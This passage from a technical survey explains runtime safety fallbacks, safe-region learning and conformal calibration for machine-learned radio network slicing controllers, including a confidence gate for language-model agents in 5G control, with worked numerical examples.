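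A stronger check is possible when the dynamics are known. *Real-Time Hard Peak Age-of-Information Safety with No-Regret Learning* (2026) limits the age of the newest update received from each source. This age grows steadily and drops when a fresh update arrives, so a scheduler can calculate which sources it has to serve now. The paper proves that no deadline is missed in the modelled state, provided that each slot has at least one allocation that meets all the deadlines. Slice latency does not change in such a predictable way, so SafeSlice has to learn its cost model.

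A shield can also enforce plain prohibitions. *FAROS* (Eftekhari, Mortazavi and colleagues, 2026) describes a slicing controller with six possible actions, such as raising a slice's resources by 10 percent or switching its scheduler, and a rule-based arbiter that checks the learned policy's proposals. Over 150,000 decisions, the arbiter changed 22.61 percent of the proposals and cut the share of prohibited actions from 16.79 percent to zero. The trained policy kept proposing prohibited actions, so the zero rate depends on the arbiter working. The team declines to call the filter a safety certificate. Avoiding prohibited actions keeps service within its limits only if the right actions are prohibited.

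### Handing control to a trusted fallback

The Simplex architecture pairs an unverified advanced controller with a simpler, trusted one and adds a rule for switching between them. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) presents it as a useful model for mobile networks. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) explains that the architecture is appealing because engineers have to verify only the simpler controller and the switching rule, both of which are small and deterministic. A monitor's guarantee holds only if enough of its measurements can be trusted.

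The switch has to happen while the fallback can still recover. Suppose the URLLC queue must stay below a limit Q, can grow by at most g bytes per millisecond, and the fallback takes effect τ milliseconds after the monitor reacts. The monitor then has to react at

Q − g·τ

or earlier. Take a limit of 1,000 bytes and a slice with no spare capacity, joined by one more URLLC user who sends about 11 bytes per millisecond. If the fallback takes effect within 1 ms, the monitor can wait until the queue reaches 989 bytes. At the slicing xApp's interval of 250 ms, the queue could grow by about 2,800 bytes before the fallback acts, so no threshold is early enough.

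For this reason, *Agentic Quantum Deep Reinforcement Learning for RAN Slicing* (2026) places the fallback inside the scheduler. When the oldest waiting URLLC packet nears its delay limit, a fixed rule replaces the learned schedule and serves the packets with the earliest deadlines first. This helps if some packets have time to spare, but if all of them are close to their deadlines, the slice also needs more resource blocks.

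### OnSlicing and its daily budget

*OnSlicing* (Liu, Choi and Han, 2021) used a fallback to protect users while its agents learned on the network. Each slice has its own agent, which allocates radio, transport and computing resources. The testbed had 4G and 5G base stations, three smartphones and three slices: augmented reality with an average latency limit of 500 ms, video at 30 frames per second, and remote control with a reliability target of 99.999 percent.

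A slice's shortfall in each period is the fraction by which it misses its target, so video at 20 frames per second instead of 30 falls short by 33 percent. A slice violates its agreement if its average shortfall over a day exceeds 5 percent. The trusted controller, or baseline, is rule-based and uses a grid search to find the fewest resources that meet the target at each traffic level.

A neural network predicts the cost that the baseline would add over the rest of the day, as a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. OnSlicing hands over to the baseline until the end of the day when

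(cost so far) + μ + η·σ ≥ T·C

where T is the number of periods, C is the 5 percent limit and η sets the degree of caution. With 96 periods of 15 minutes, the budget is 4.8. Suppose that a slice has used 3.2, that μ is 0.9 and σ is 0.4, and that η is 1. The total is 4.5, so the agent keeps control. If its next action costs 0.5 and the prediction stays the same, the total is 5.0 and the baseline takes over. The expected cost for the day is then 4.6, still within the budget. The rule spends the budget on learning but tries to keep enough for the baseline to finish the day.

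An agent with a fixed penalty violated the agreement more than 30 percent of the time at some points during online learning, while the baseline never did. Liu and colleagues then compared several versions of OnSlicing during the learning phase:

| Version | Resources used | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Switches when the predicted total reaches the budget | 29.07 percent | 0.06 percent |
| Switches only after the budget is spent | 30.81 percent | 0.33 percent |
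| Never switches | 29.64 percent | 2.94 percent |
| Switches on predictions with heavy added noise | 52.91 percent | 1.03 percent |

Even the version that never switches did far better than the fixed-penalty agent, probably largely because it starts by imitating the baseline and learns its penalty weight. Adding predictive switching removed nearly all the remaining violations without using more resources.

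*Deep Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Network Slicing* (Liu, Choi and Han, 2022) describes a simpler rule that checks one action at a time. If a neural network predicts with high confidence that the agent's action will break the service-level agreement, the baseline takes over. Violations reached 15 percent without switching to the baseline and about 1 percent with switching.

The 5 percent budget is generous for the remote-control slice. If that slice delivers only 95 percent of its messages all day, its average cost is just under 5 percent, and OnSlicing counts no violation. The result is therefore evidence that switching protects a daily average, but not evidence of URLLC reliability.

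### Learning which settings are safe

An operator can also work out which settings are safe and confine the learned controller to them. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Causal Online Learning of Safe Regions in Cloud Radio Access Networks*, do this for a network whose base-station software runs on shared servers, where processor time is one of the resources to allocate. Their method, COL, calls a setting u safe if

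P(specification holds | do(u)) ≥ δ

The specification might be that throughput stays above 5 Mbit/s for five minutes. The notation do(u) means that the operator sets u, which differs from finding u in a log. Suppose quiet and busy periods are equally common, and the share of late packets is as follows:

| Processor cores | Quiet periods | Busy periods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 percent | 40 percent |
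| 2 | 1 percent | 10 percent |

Using two cores makes fewer packets late than using one, in both quiet and busy periods. But if operators use one core in 90 percent of quiet periods and two cores in 90 percent of busy ones, 5.8 percent of packets in the log are late with one core and 9.1 percent with two. To estimate the effect of setting the number of cores, we average the late-packet rates for each setting, weighting quiet and busy periods equally. This gives 21 percent with one core and 5.5 percent with two.

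A causal graph is a diagram of which variables influence which. It shows when such a correction is possible and what to correct for. Hammar and colleagues drew theirs, which has 220 variables and 367 arrows, from knowledge of the network's design. Statistical tests found no conflict between the graph and the measurements, though that does not prove the graph correct.

The safe region grows step by step:

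1. COL observes the network in normal operation and uses the graph to estimate which settings are safe.
2. It fits a Gaussian process, a model that gives each setting an estimated probability m of meeting the specification, along with an uncertainty that is smaller near settings already tried.
3. It accepts only settings for which m − κ ≥ δ, where κ is a margin for the uncertainty.
4. Among these it tries the one with the most uncertainty per unit of cost, and checks whether the specification holds.
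5. It updates the model and repeats until it has spent its budget for trials.

With δ = 0.8, a setting with m = 0.93 and a margin of 0.2 is outside the region because its score, 0.93 − 0.2 = 0.73, is below δ. If a successful trial of a nearby setting cuts the margin to 0.1, the score rises to 0.83 and the first setting enters the region.

The whole estimated region is guaranteed to lie inside the true region with probability at least α. This guarantee requires independent data collected under unchanging conditions, and a true safety probability that varies smoothly enough with the settings for the model to represent it. The initial estimate also depends on a correct causal graph. Queues violate the independence requirement, and daily traffic patterns change the conditions.

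On the testbed, the team used α = 0.7 and δ = 0.8. If the conditions hold, a setting from the region meets the specification at least 0.7 × 0.8 = 56 percent of the time. The actual rate may be much higher, but the guaranteed rate is far below what URLLC requires. Raising δ to 0.99999 would require enough trials to distinguish a failure rate of one in 100,000 from two in 100,000.

In a simulation with fixed conditions, COL made about six unsafe trials before it settled, while two constrained reinforcement learning methods made more than 60,000. The comparison is rough because COL maps the region, while those methods look for a good policy. When the load rose over time, COL made about 20 unsafe trials.

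The testbed ran real 5G software for four base stations over simulated radio links, and the team first recorded a week of normal operation. In one experiment, COL learned how much processor time is safe. The recording covered only 0.6 to 1.0 cores of a possible 0.3 to 3, so the causal estimate helped little and COL needed several unsafe trials. In the other experiment, COL learned when a busy cell should hand users to its neighbour while keeping the variation in packet delay below 3.75 ms. The recording covered the full range of settings, and COL needed about a tenth as many trials as a version without the causal estimate.

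Hammar and colleagues propose the region as a guardrail for learned controllers but leave building such controllers to future work. COL tests a setting by applying it and observing the results, so a controller that switches between safe settings every few seconds could still cause problems that no trial revealed. The probability also averages over traffic conditions, so a setting can be safe on average but unsafe during a rare surge.

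### Switching too late

Kumar (2026), in *Toward a Layer-2 Trigger for AI/ML Lifecycle Management in 6G*, measured how much delay reduces the benefit of correcting a learned controller. He simulated 150 learned controllers taking over just as network conditions changed, and added up how far service fell short afterwards. Without any correction, the average shortfall was 47.02. Returning to the old controller once performance crossed a threshold cut it to 20.53 with no delay, but only to 46.29 with a delay of five control steps. A method that shifts control gradually and backs off when conditions worsen did better, cutting the shortfall by 83.9 percent with no delay, about 26 percent with a five-step delay and 5.6 percent with a 40-step delay. The steps in this simplified model have no fixed length in milliseconds.

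Detection takes time too. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) compares a simulated copy of the network with live measurements and returns to the best action so far when the two disagree. It smooths the disagreement to avoid reacting to noise. If the disagreement jumps from zero to a constant m, the smoothed value crosses the threshold h after

ln(1 − h/m) / ln β

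steps, rounded up, where β is the smoothing factor. With m twice the threshold, this takes 7 steps for β = 0.9 and 35 steps for β = 0.98.

The check also has to fit within the control interval. *Criticality-Based Guard Rail Validation for AI Agent Decisions in Autonomous Telecom Networks* (2026) has several external validators approve high-risk actions, but an xApp doesn't have time for that. The paper's faster version only checks actions against stored bounds, passes doubtful ones to the slower RIC, and looks for harmful patterns afterward. The paper acknowledges that this gives less protection. Kumar recommends that each network node keep a fallback it can start by itself, so that a lost message cannot delay it. A later section covers how 3GPP signals the switch to a fallback.

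### Switching too often

If a monitor returns control to the learned policy too early, control can switch back and forth between the policy and the fallback. Suppose the fallback gives the URLLC slice 20 blocks and the queue empties. The learned policy then takes over and cuts the slice back to 8 blocks, so the queue grows and delays more packets until the fallback takes over again.

One remedy is to require a much shorter queue for handing control back than for taking it away. Another is a minimum time between changes. *Taming the Agentic RAN* (2026), which coordinates AI agents that adjust slice quotas, sets this minimum to 8 s because a change takes an estimated 7 s to go through the control loop, including the agents' 5 s decision interval. With a shorter minimum, the system could react to measurements from before its last change. A fallback is safer if the minimum applies only to handing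 control back, since delaying the takeover leaves the unsafe controller in charge.

*A Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Framework for Reliable Wireless Autonomy* (2026) caps how often a safety mechanism may override the agent, to preserve its autonomy. This cap is compatible with a strict safety limit only if the policy rarely proposes unsafe actions.

### What caution costs

Overriding an action usually uses more capacity. After training, OnSlicing used 20.19 percent of the resources, while its baseline used 52.18 percent. If the baseline ran a tenth of the time, average use would rise to about 23.4 percent, so occasional switching adds little. Switching uses much more when the predictor is poor. With heavy noise in its predictions, OnSlicing used as much as the baseline alone and still had more violations.

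Shields can also prevent a policy from taking a better action that is also safe. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a study of robot control, notes that a shield may force a safe but inferior policy in dangerous situations. Frequent overrides also slow learning. OnSlicing discards the baseline's experience when it trains the agent, so the agent learns nothing while the baseline is in control.

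Operators should therefore compare the protected policy with the fallback alone. In the FAROS experiments, a fixed rule achieved a higher reward than the learned policy with its arbiter (0.3015 against 0.2778). Service recovered within ten steps in 97.57 percent of cases with the fixed rule and 90.56 percent with the learned policy. Eftekhari and colleagues claim no advantage over simple threshold rules. Their simulator uses assumed responses to each action and no shared limit on resource blocks, so the ranking could differ in a real cell. But if a simple rule is both safer and more efficient, the learned policy adds risk without a capacity gain.

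### Cells that a fallback cannot rescue

Every design in this section needs at least one safe action to be available. If a cell has 50 resource blocks, the URLLC slice needs 20 to meet its delay limit, and video streams with guaranteed rates need 35, no division of the blocks meets both targets. SafeSlice's set of safe allocations is then empty, and its algorithm has no rule for that case. In a larger emulation, OnSlicing kept violations low only until the number of users overwhelmed the system. On the 4G testbed, which could not carry peak traffic, it averaged 0.66 percent violations, compared with none on 5G.

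When capacity runs short, a slicing xApp can raise an alarm, as RSLAQ does, but it cannot add capacity. The network therefore has to reduce demand, for example by refusing new sessions or lowering video quality, and the operator has to decide beforehand which customers lose service first.

The effects also outlast the surge. Suppose a URLLC queue has reached 2,000 bytes, and the fallback serves 25 bytes per millisecond while 23 more arrive. The queue takes one second to empty. If the delay limit is 10 ms, every packet that arrives in the first 0.87 seconds is late, even though the fallback is working as designed.

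## Calibrating a black-box controller with data

SafeSlice's safety layer relies on latency predictions with a typical error of about 4 ms, and its design does not control how often such an error lets a bad allocation through. Calibration controls that rate by comparing a model's outputs with actual outcomes in data held back from training, then setting a margin or threshold so that the error rate meets a stated limit. It doesn't require looking inside the model, so it works for a vendor's sealed software as well as for a neural network. Conformal prediction, the best-known method, turns any predictor's output into a set that contains the true value with a chosen probability.

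### Conformal prediction from a held-out set

Suppose that the slicing xApp has a model that forecasts how many URLLC bits will arrive in the busiest slot of the next 250 ms. The forecast is sometimes too low, and the engineer wants an upper limit that demand exceeds at most 10 percent of the time, so the error level α is 0.1. Conformal prediction finds the limit as follows:

1. The engineer collects n past decisions that played no part in training, each with its forecast and the demand that followed. This is the calibration set.
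2. Each decision gets a score, here the actual demand minus the forecast. A large score means that the forecast was much too low.
3. The engineer sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one in position k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score q.
4. For a new decision, the prediction set contains every demand up to the forecast plus q.

With 99 past decisions, k is 90. If the 90th smallest score is 600 bits and the new forecast is 2,000 bits, the set contains every demand up to 2,600 bits. *Calibrating Wireless AI via Meta-Learned Context-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Yoo, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes the general method, in which the score can be any measure of how badly an outcome fits the forecast.

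The proof ranks the new decision's score among the 99 old ones, from smallest to largest. If the 100 scores are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It therefore has a 90 percent probability of falling in the first 90 places, in which case the demand lies inside the set. The proof assumes nothing about the model's accuracy or the shape of the distribution. A poor model still gives a valid set, but its large scores may make the set too wide to be useful.

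Samples are exchangeable if they are drawn independently under unchanging conditions. Consecutive measurements from a cell are usually not exchangeable, because a busy 15 minutes produces a run of similar scores, and data logged one evening may not resemble data from the next morning.

The 90 percent is also an average over all situations. Suppose 80 percent of decisions fall in quiet periods, when demand exceeds the limit 2 percent of the time, and 20 percent fall in busy periods, when demand exceeds it 42 percent of the time. The overall rate is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 42 = 10 percent, so the guarantee holds despite the frequent failures in busy periods.

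### How many samples a strict limit takes

The method works only if position k exists in the sorted list, so k can be at most n:

(1 − α)(n + 1) ≤ n, so α(n + 1) ≥ 1, so n ≥ 1/α − 1

An error level of 10 percent requires at least 9 calibration samples, 1 percent requires 99, and 1 in 100,000 requires 99,999. With fewer samples, the method has to set q to infinity, and the xApp would reserve the whole cell for URLLC at every decision. With exactly the minimum number, q is the largest score in the calibration set.

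At one decision every 250 ms, 99,999 samples take about 7 hours to collect, or longer if consecutive scores are correlated. If q is the largest of n independent scores, the true error rate exceeds α with probability (1 − α)ⁿ, which is 37 percent for 99,999 samples. The conformal guarantee still holds because it averages over calibration sets. An engineer who wants 95 percent confidence that the error rate is at most α with the particular set at hand needs about 300,000 samples, the same number as for a test without failures.

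### From a prediction set to resource blocks

The controller turns a set of possible demands into a resource decision by allocating enough blocks for the largest demand in the set. If a block carries 300 bits per slot, the forecast of 2,000 bits needs seven blocks and the calibrated limit of 2,600 bits needs nine. In a cell with 50 blocks, the two extra blocks take up 4 percent of capacity. A more accurate model would need a smaller margin.

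Simeone, Park and Zecchin (2025), in *Conformal Calibration*, state the general rule. Let x be the decision, y the unknown quantity, R(x, y) the harm that results and Γ a prediction set that contains y with probability at least 1 − β. The controller picks x so that

R(x, y) ≤ γ for every y in Γ

The harm then stays within γ with probability at least 1 − β. If the harm is always between 0 and 1, its average is at most γ + β, because it exceeds γ with probability at most β.

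The shape of the prediction set affects how much capacity is lost to caution. Simeone and colleagues consider a device that shares spectrum with a licensed user and has to limit its interference without knowing the channel between them. The channel gain may stay steady or drop sharply. An interval around a single forecast has to be wide enough to cover both outcomes, so it also includes unlikely values on the other side of the forecast. A set built from several sampled forecasts can consist of short, separate ranges, which lets the device transmit at noticeably higher power with the same guarantee.

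*Risk-Aware Safe Hierarchical Learning for Robust eMBB-URLLC Resource Allocation in O-RAN* (Hussain, Gurer and colleagues, 2026) builds such a margin into a slicing controller. The controller assigns 24 wide resource blocks to six URLLC and eight eMBB users every 10 ms, or 20 slots. The score for each interval is the largest underestimate of any URLLC user's demand in any slot. The controller takes the 90th percentile of up to 2,048 recent scores, adds it to each user's forecast and calculates the rate needed to meet a 5 ms deadline. If the planned blocks cannot provide that rate under a cautious channel estimate, a safety layer moves up to two blocks from eMBB to URLLC.

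The demand margin may fail with probability 0.1 and the channel margin with probability 0.001. Adding these gives a limit of 10.1 percent on the chance that an allocation passes the check and still provides too little rate in the first slot of the interval. The limit assumes that the demand margin covers 90 percent of intervals, which Hussain and colleagues leave to be checked against measurements. If two blocks are not enough, the layer moves the most useful ones and accepts the shortfall.

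In simulation, 1.35 percent of URLLC packets missed their deadline, compared with 3.73 percent when a fixed rule reserved half the blocks for URLLC. Total eMBB throughput was also higher, at 26.2 against 23.9 Mbit/s. The comparison is of whole systems, so it does not show how much of the gain came from the calibrated margin. The simulator also leaves out decoding errors. The target miss rate was 5 percent, and a window of 2,048 scores cannot support a target below 1/2,049, which is about 49 times the URLLC limit.

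Sometimes the number of blocks is fixed and the operator wants to know what reliability it supports. If only eight blocks are free, they cover 2,400 bits, 400 more than the forecast. If 14 of the 99 calibration scores are above 400, the matching error level is (14 + 1)/100, or 15 percent. The ordinary proof assumes that the engineer chose α beforehand, so it does not cover a level calculated from the data. *Post-Hoc Conformal Prediction for Reliable Wireless Communications* (2026) addresses this case with backward conformal prediction, a variant that fixes the size of the prediction set first and then infers the error level.

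### Limiting an average loss

Conformal risk control extends the method from a yes-or-no error to any bounded loss that never grows when the set grows. For losses between 0 and 1, the engineer picks the smallest sets for which

(total loss on the calibration set + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

If the data are exchangeable, the expected loss on a new case is then at most α. The added 1 is the largest possible loss on that case.

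Kalør and Ohtsuki (2025), in *Black-Box Edge AI Model Selection with Conformal Latency and Accuracy Guarantees*, combine this with a separate limit on delay. A sensor sends an image over a radio link to a server, which runs one of several recognition models and returns a set of labels. Larger models tend to be more accurate but take longer. The method limits the expected loss among answers that arrive on time to α, and the chance of a late answer to β. Suppose the loss is 1 when the set omits the right label and 0 otherwise. If α is 5 percent and β is 1 percent, a set with the right label arrives on time in at least 0.99 × 0.95 ≈ 94 percent of cases.

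### Choosing settings with learn-then-test

Many controllers don't produce a forecast that an engineer could widen. A vendor's scheduler might expose only a few settings, such as a fairness weight and a transmit power. The operator can test several combinations of these settings and choose one, but the combination with the best test result may have come out ahead by chance. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection*, explain how the learn-then-test method corrects for this. Let R(λ) be the true average loss under combination λ, for example the share of late packets.

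1. The engineer lists K candidate settings, which may come from any search on other data.
2. For each candidate, the engineer measures the average loss R̂ on n calibration samples.
3. The null hypothesis for each candidate is that it is unreliable, meaning R(λ) > α. The evidence against it is a p-value, which limits the chance of so good a result from an unreliable setting. For independent losses between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives p = exp(−2n(α − R̂)²) when R̂ is below α, and p = 1 otherwise.
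4. The engineer keeps every candidate with p ≤ δ/K, a rule known as the Bonferroni correction.
5. Among these, the engineer picks whichever does best on another measure, such as throughput.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every setting kept in step 4 has a true average loss of at most α. Step 5 can therefore reuse the same data without weakening the guarantee.

With 20 candidates, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, a setting passes if its p-value is 0.005 or lower. A setting with an average loss of 0.06 over 1,000 samples has p = 0.041 and fails. With the same average loss over 2,000 samples, it has p = 0.0017 and passes. Fixed-sequence testing can require less data. The engineer orders the candidates before looking at the calibration results, tests each at the full level δ and stops at the first that fails. The setting with p = 0.041 would then pass, unless a candidate ahead of it had already failed.

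Hoeffding's formula is far too loose for URLLC. To show with 95 percent confidence that a single setting loses at most 1 packet in 100,000, it requires about 15 billion packets without a loss, while the exact binomial calculation requires about 300,000. With 20 candidates and the Bonferroni correction, the binomial calculation requires about 600,000 packets per candidate.

An adaptive version saves data by dropping weak candidates early. It replaces the p-value with an e-value, which works like the winnings from a series of bets that a setting is reliable. Each candidate starts with one unit. If the setting is unreliable, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the chance that the winnings ever reach 20 units is at most 5 percent. The engineer can therefore check the total after every measurement and stop when it is high enough. Simeone and colleagues applied both versions to a scheduler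 with a fairness setting and a power setting, using the same amount of data. The adaptive version could certify settings for average latency limits below 7 ms, where the one-off version could certify none, and it found settings that served low-priority users more efficiently.

The three methods limit different quantities:

| Method | Guarantee | What the probability or average covers |
|---|---|---|
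| Conformal prediction | The true value lies outside the set with probability at most α | Calibration data and the new case together |
| Conformal risk control | The expected loss on the new case is at most α | Calibration data and the new case together |
| Learn-then-test | The chosen setting has an average loss above α with probability at most δ | Calibration data only |

α and δ are easy to confuse. Simeone and colleagues give the example of a requirement that latency exceed 1 ms with probability at most 1 in 100,000. If an engineer uses average latency as the loss, with α set to 1 ms and δ to 1 in 100,000, the guarantee limits the chance of choosing a setting whose average latency is above 1 ms, but the share of late packets could still be large. To limit that share, the engineer has to count each late packet as a loss of 1 and set α to 1 in 100,000.

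### A URLLC scheduler that recalibrates after every frame

All three methods calibrate once, on past data, and lose their guarantee when conditions change. *Guaranteed Dynamic Scheduling of Ultra-Reliable Low-Latency Traffic via Conformal Prediction* (Cohen, Park and colleagues, 2023) avoids the exchangeability assumption by recalibrating after every frame. Its scheduler handles uplink traffic, where URLLC devices have no time to request capacity, so the base station has to reserve slots before it is clear which ones the devices will need.

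Time is divided into frames of S slots. At the start of each frame, the scheduler reserves some slots for URLLC and leaves the rest to eMBB. At most one URLLC packet arrives per slot, and it must be sent in that slot or one of the next L slots, before the frame ends. If any packet lacks its own reserved slot within that limit, the whole frame counts as a failure.

For example, suppose L is 2, packets arrive in slots 2, 4, 7 and 8, and the scheduler has reserved slots 1, 3, 6, 9, 11 and 12. The first three packets go out in slots 3, 6 and 9. The last packet could use slot 8, 9 or 10, but slot 9 is taken and the other two belong to eMBB, so the frame fails. If the scheduler had reserved slot 10 instead of slot 11, the frame would have succeeded with the same number of reserved slots.

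The scheduler uses a model that assigns a probability to each possible arrival pattern, and proceeds as follows in frame f:

1. It sorts the patterns from most to least likely and keeps the fewest whose probabilities add up to at least 1 − α_f, where α_f is the current error allowance.
2. It finds slots that cover all the kept patterns, working backwards from the last slot. If a packet in any pattern still needs the slot under consideration, the scheduler reserves that slot. In every pattern it then crosses off the latest remaining packet that could use it.
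3. The frame runs, and the devices report whether any packet went without a slot. The result r is 1 for success and 0 for failure.
4. The scheduler updates a threshold, θ_{f+1} = θ_f + γ·(r − (1 − α)), where α is the target failure rate and γ is the step size.
5. It converts the threshold into the next allowance, α_{f+1} = ½(1 − cos(πθ_{f+1})), with an allowance of 0 for thresholds below 0 and of 1 for thresholds above 1.

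The greedy search in step 2 saves slots by sharing them between patterns. Suppose that L is 1 and that one kept pattern has arrivals in slots 2 and 4, while the other has arrivals in slots 3 and 4. The scheduler reserves slot 4 and removes the slot 4 packet from both patterns. It then reserves slot 3, which serves the remaining packet of either pattern, so two reserved slots are enough for arrivals in three different slots.

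Step 4 has the same form as OLLA, which corrects link adaptation after each transmission. With a 10 percent failure target and a step size of 0.01, a failure changes the threshold by 0.01 × (0 − 0.9) = −0.009 and a success changes it by 0.01 × (1 − 0.9) = +0.001.

| | OLLA | Conformal scheduler |
|---|---|---|
| What it adjusts | Signal estimate, in dB | Threshold θ, without a unit |
| After a failure | −0.9 dB | −0.009 |
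| After a success | +0.1 dB | +0.001 |
| What counts as a failure | A block with errors | A frame in which a packet had no slot in time |
| Failure rate with no drift | 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 10 percent | 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.009) = 10 percent |

A lower threshold makes the scheduler keep more patterns and reserve more slots, as a lower offset makes link adaptation more cautious.

The guarantee also follows in the same way. Adding up the updates over F frames gives

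success rate − (1 − α) = (θ_{F+1} − θ₁) / (γ·F)

If the threshold stays in a fixed range, the right-hand side shrinks in proportion to 1/F for any sequence of arrivals and any predictor, however bad. The threshold cannot fall without limit if the scheduler reserves every slot when the allowance is 0, because with at most one arrival per slot, that frame always succeeds and the threshold rises again. With the steps above, the threshold starts at about 0.205 and never drops below −0.009, so at most 12.1 percent of frames fail over 1,000 frames and at most 10.02 percent over 100,000.

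The threshold can rise too far during a night without URLLC traffic, because every empty frame counts as a success. Over 10,000 such frames it rises by 10, and when traffic returns, the scheduler would reserve nothing until about 1,100 frames had failed. The long-run failure rate would still meet the target, because it includes the empty frames. Capping the threshold at 1 prevents this buildup, and the limit on failures still holds because a cap only makes the scheduler more cautious.

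### What the scheduler achieved and what it cost eMBB

Cohen and colleagues simulated frames of 12 slots, each with up to six URLLC packets and a delay limit of one slot. Between frames, the number of packets rose by one with probability 0.16 and fell by one with the same probability. The step size in this run was 0.1, so the threshold moved ten times as fast as in the example above.

A model that assumed a probability of 0.02 for each change underestimated how often traffic would change. A scheduler using it covered only 82 percent of frames, short of the 90 percent target. A model that assumed 0.40 overestimated how often traffic would change, and the scheduler using it covered 98 percent of frames but left only 45 percent of the slots to eMBB. Recalibration brought coverage to 90 percent in both cases and raised the eMBB share to 66 percent with the second model.

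With the overconfident model, recalibration has to take slots from eMBB to reach the target. Even an accurate model leaves eMBB fewer slots than a scheduler that knew the arrivals in advance would. Traffic in this simulation averages about three packets per frame, so that scheduler would reserve about three slots on average and leave 75 percent to eMBB.

Another experiment used 4,000 frames, a 99 percent target and many combinations of real and assumed traffic. When real and assumed traffic differed, the scheduler that relied on its model was either below the target or well above it, while the recalibrated one stayed close to 99 percent. No run tested a target failure rate near 1 in 100,000.

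### Why this does not guarantee each packet

The guarantee is a long-run average over frames, so the failures may all come in a row, which could halt a factory robot. It also applies to frames rather than packets, so if the 10 percent of frames that fail each carry six packets, twice the average, up to 20 percent of packets could be late.

The scheduler also depends on devices reporting failures, but a device that lacked the capacity to send a frame may also be unable to send the report. If a fifth of failed frames go unreported and the scheduler counts them as successes, it holds the reported failure rate at 10 percent while the true rate is 12.5 percent.

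The limit of one packet per slot is a strong assumption in a factory, where a single event can trigger many sensors at once. If more packets arrive than the frame has slots, even reserving every slot leaves some packets unserved, and the threshold keeps falling, as OLLA's offset does for a meter in a basement. The model also treats a packet as delivered once it has a slot, so radio errors would cause additional losses.

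Very small targets make recovery slow. With α at 1 in 100,000 and a step size of 0.01, a failure lowers the threshold by almost 0.01, and a success raises it by 0.0000001. The threshold that matches this target is only about 0.002, so one failure pushes it below zero, where it stays for about 80,000 successful frames, or 13 minutes if a frame lasts 10 ms. Meanwhile, the scheduler reserves every slot it might need, which can leave none for eMBB.

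A smaller step size shortens the lockout but weakens the guarantee over short periods. With a step size of 0.0001, a single failure reduces eMBB capacity far less. But the bound on the failure rate then takes about 2.1 million frames, or nearly six hours, to fall to 2 in 100,000, which is still twice the target.

### Calibration before, during and after deployment

Simeone and colleagues combine these methods into a framework for a model's whole life cycle. Before deployment, the operator calibrates prediction sets or settings on past data. While the model runs, an update like the URLLC scheduler's corrects for changing conditions and for conflicts with other applications (covered in a later section).

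A localised update makes the threshold depend on the input instead of being the same everywhere. In a test on a base station that tries a few antenna beams before choosing one, both the localised and the uniform threshold kept the average loss of signal quality near the target over 10,000 steps. The localised one left fewer beams to try, so the base station sent fewer test signals.

Updating during operation needs feedback, which is not always available. Yoo and colleagues therefore study how an operator can use calibration data from other conditions. They show that ordinary conformal prediction on such data has an error rate of at most α plus the distance between the input distributions in calibration and operation, measured in the same way as the gap between a simulator and a live cell.

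In the earlier example, 20 percent of the calibration data came from busy periods, and the limit failed 10 percent of the time overall, or 2 percent in quiet periods and 42 percent in busy ones. If half of the decisions now fall in busy periods, the actual error rate is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 42 = 22 percent. The distance is 0.3, so the bound allows an error rate of up to 40 percent.

Weighted conformal prediction corrects for the difference by giving more weight to calibration samples that resemble current conditions. Here each busy sample counts 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times and each quiet sample 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times, and the engineer then takes the weighted quantile of the scores. This restores the guarantee if the weights are exact and the relationship between inputs and outcomes has not changed. A new building that blocks the signal could change that relationship even if traffic stays the same.

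The weights are hard to calculate when an operator has no data from the current conditions. Yoo and colleagues train a neural network on many past contexts, each with a description such as location, load or user mobility. The network predicts which of two contexts a measurement came from, and the predicted odds give the weight. An operator can then calibrate a model for a new context without data from it, using its description. The remaining loss of coverage is at most half the average error in the weights. A small loss may not matter at a 10 percent error level, but for a limit of 1 in 100,000, the weights would need an average error of about 0.00002 or less to guarantee an error rate within twice the limit.

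After deployment, an operator may want to know how another application would have performed. For example, if the network used round robin during a traffic surge, the operator may ask whether a channel-aware scheduler would have left shorter queues. The logs show the channel-aware scheduler only when the network chose it, and conditions may have been easier then. Simeone and colleagues reweight these records to match the conditions of the surge and then build a prediction interval for each user's queue. The reweighted intervals have a coverage guarantee, whereas ordinary conformal intervals missed some of the true queue lengths in their example. Reweighting cannot help if the network never used the channel-aware scheduler under heavy load, because the logs then lack the relevant information.

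### Limiting wrong actions by language-model agents

Conformal risk control also applies to controllers that choose from a list of actions, including controllers built on language models. *Type-Safe Decision Frameworks for Agentic 5G Control* (Kourtis and Xilouris, 2026) studies models that return a probability for each permitted answer, such as each of four neighbouring cells a phone could move to. A gate lets the model act only if its highest probability is at least a threshold τ. Otherwise the network uses a safe default.

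To set the threshold, the engineer collects n decisions with known correct answers and picks the lowest τ for which

(number of calibration decisions that pass the gate and are wrong + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The chance that the model acts and is wrong is then at most α, if new decisions are exchangeable with the calibration decisions. With 99 labelled decisions and α = 0.05, at most four may be wrong actions. The method again requires at least 1/α − 1 labels, or 19 in this case, and each type of decision needs its own labels.

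The bound does not limit the share of actions that are wrong, so a gate that almost never acts can meet it even if most of its actions are mistakes. Dividing the measured rates shows that the test decisions had this problem. The table compares Laya, a small model that the team fine-tuned for these tasks, with two models that had no such training: Jev, which runs on its vendor's servers, and AnyJev, which adapts an ordinary language model.

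| Decision | Model | Acts and is wrong | Acts at all | Share of actions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handover among 4 cells | Laya | 4.3 percent | 91 percent | About 5 percent |
| Handover among 4 cells | AnyJev | 4.2 percent | 29 percent | About 14 percent |
| Severity of an anomaly | Jev | 4.2 percent | 8 percent | About half |
| Whether a slice breaks its SLA | AnyJev | 4.4 percent | 5 percent | Nearly 90 percent |

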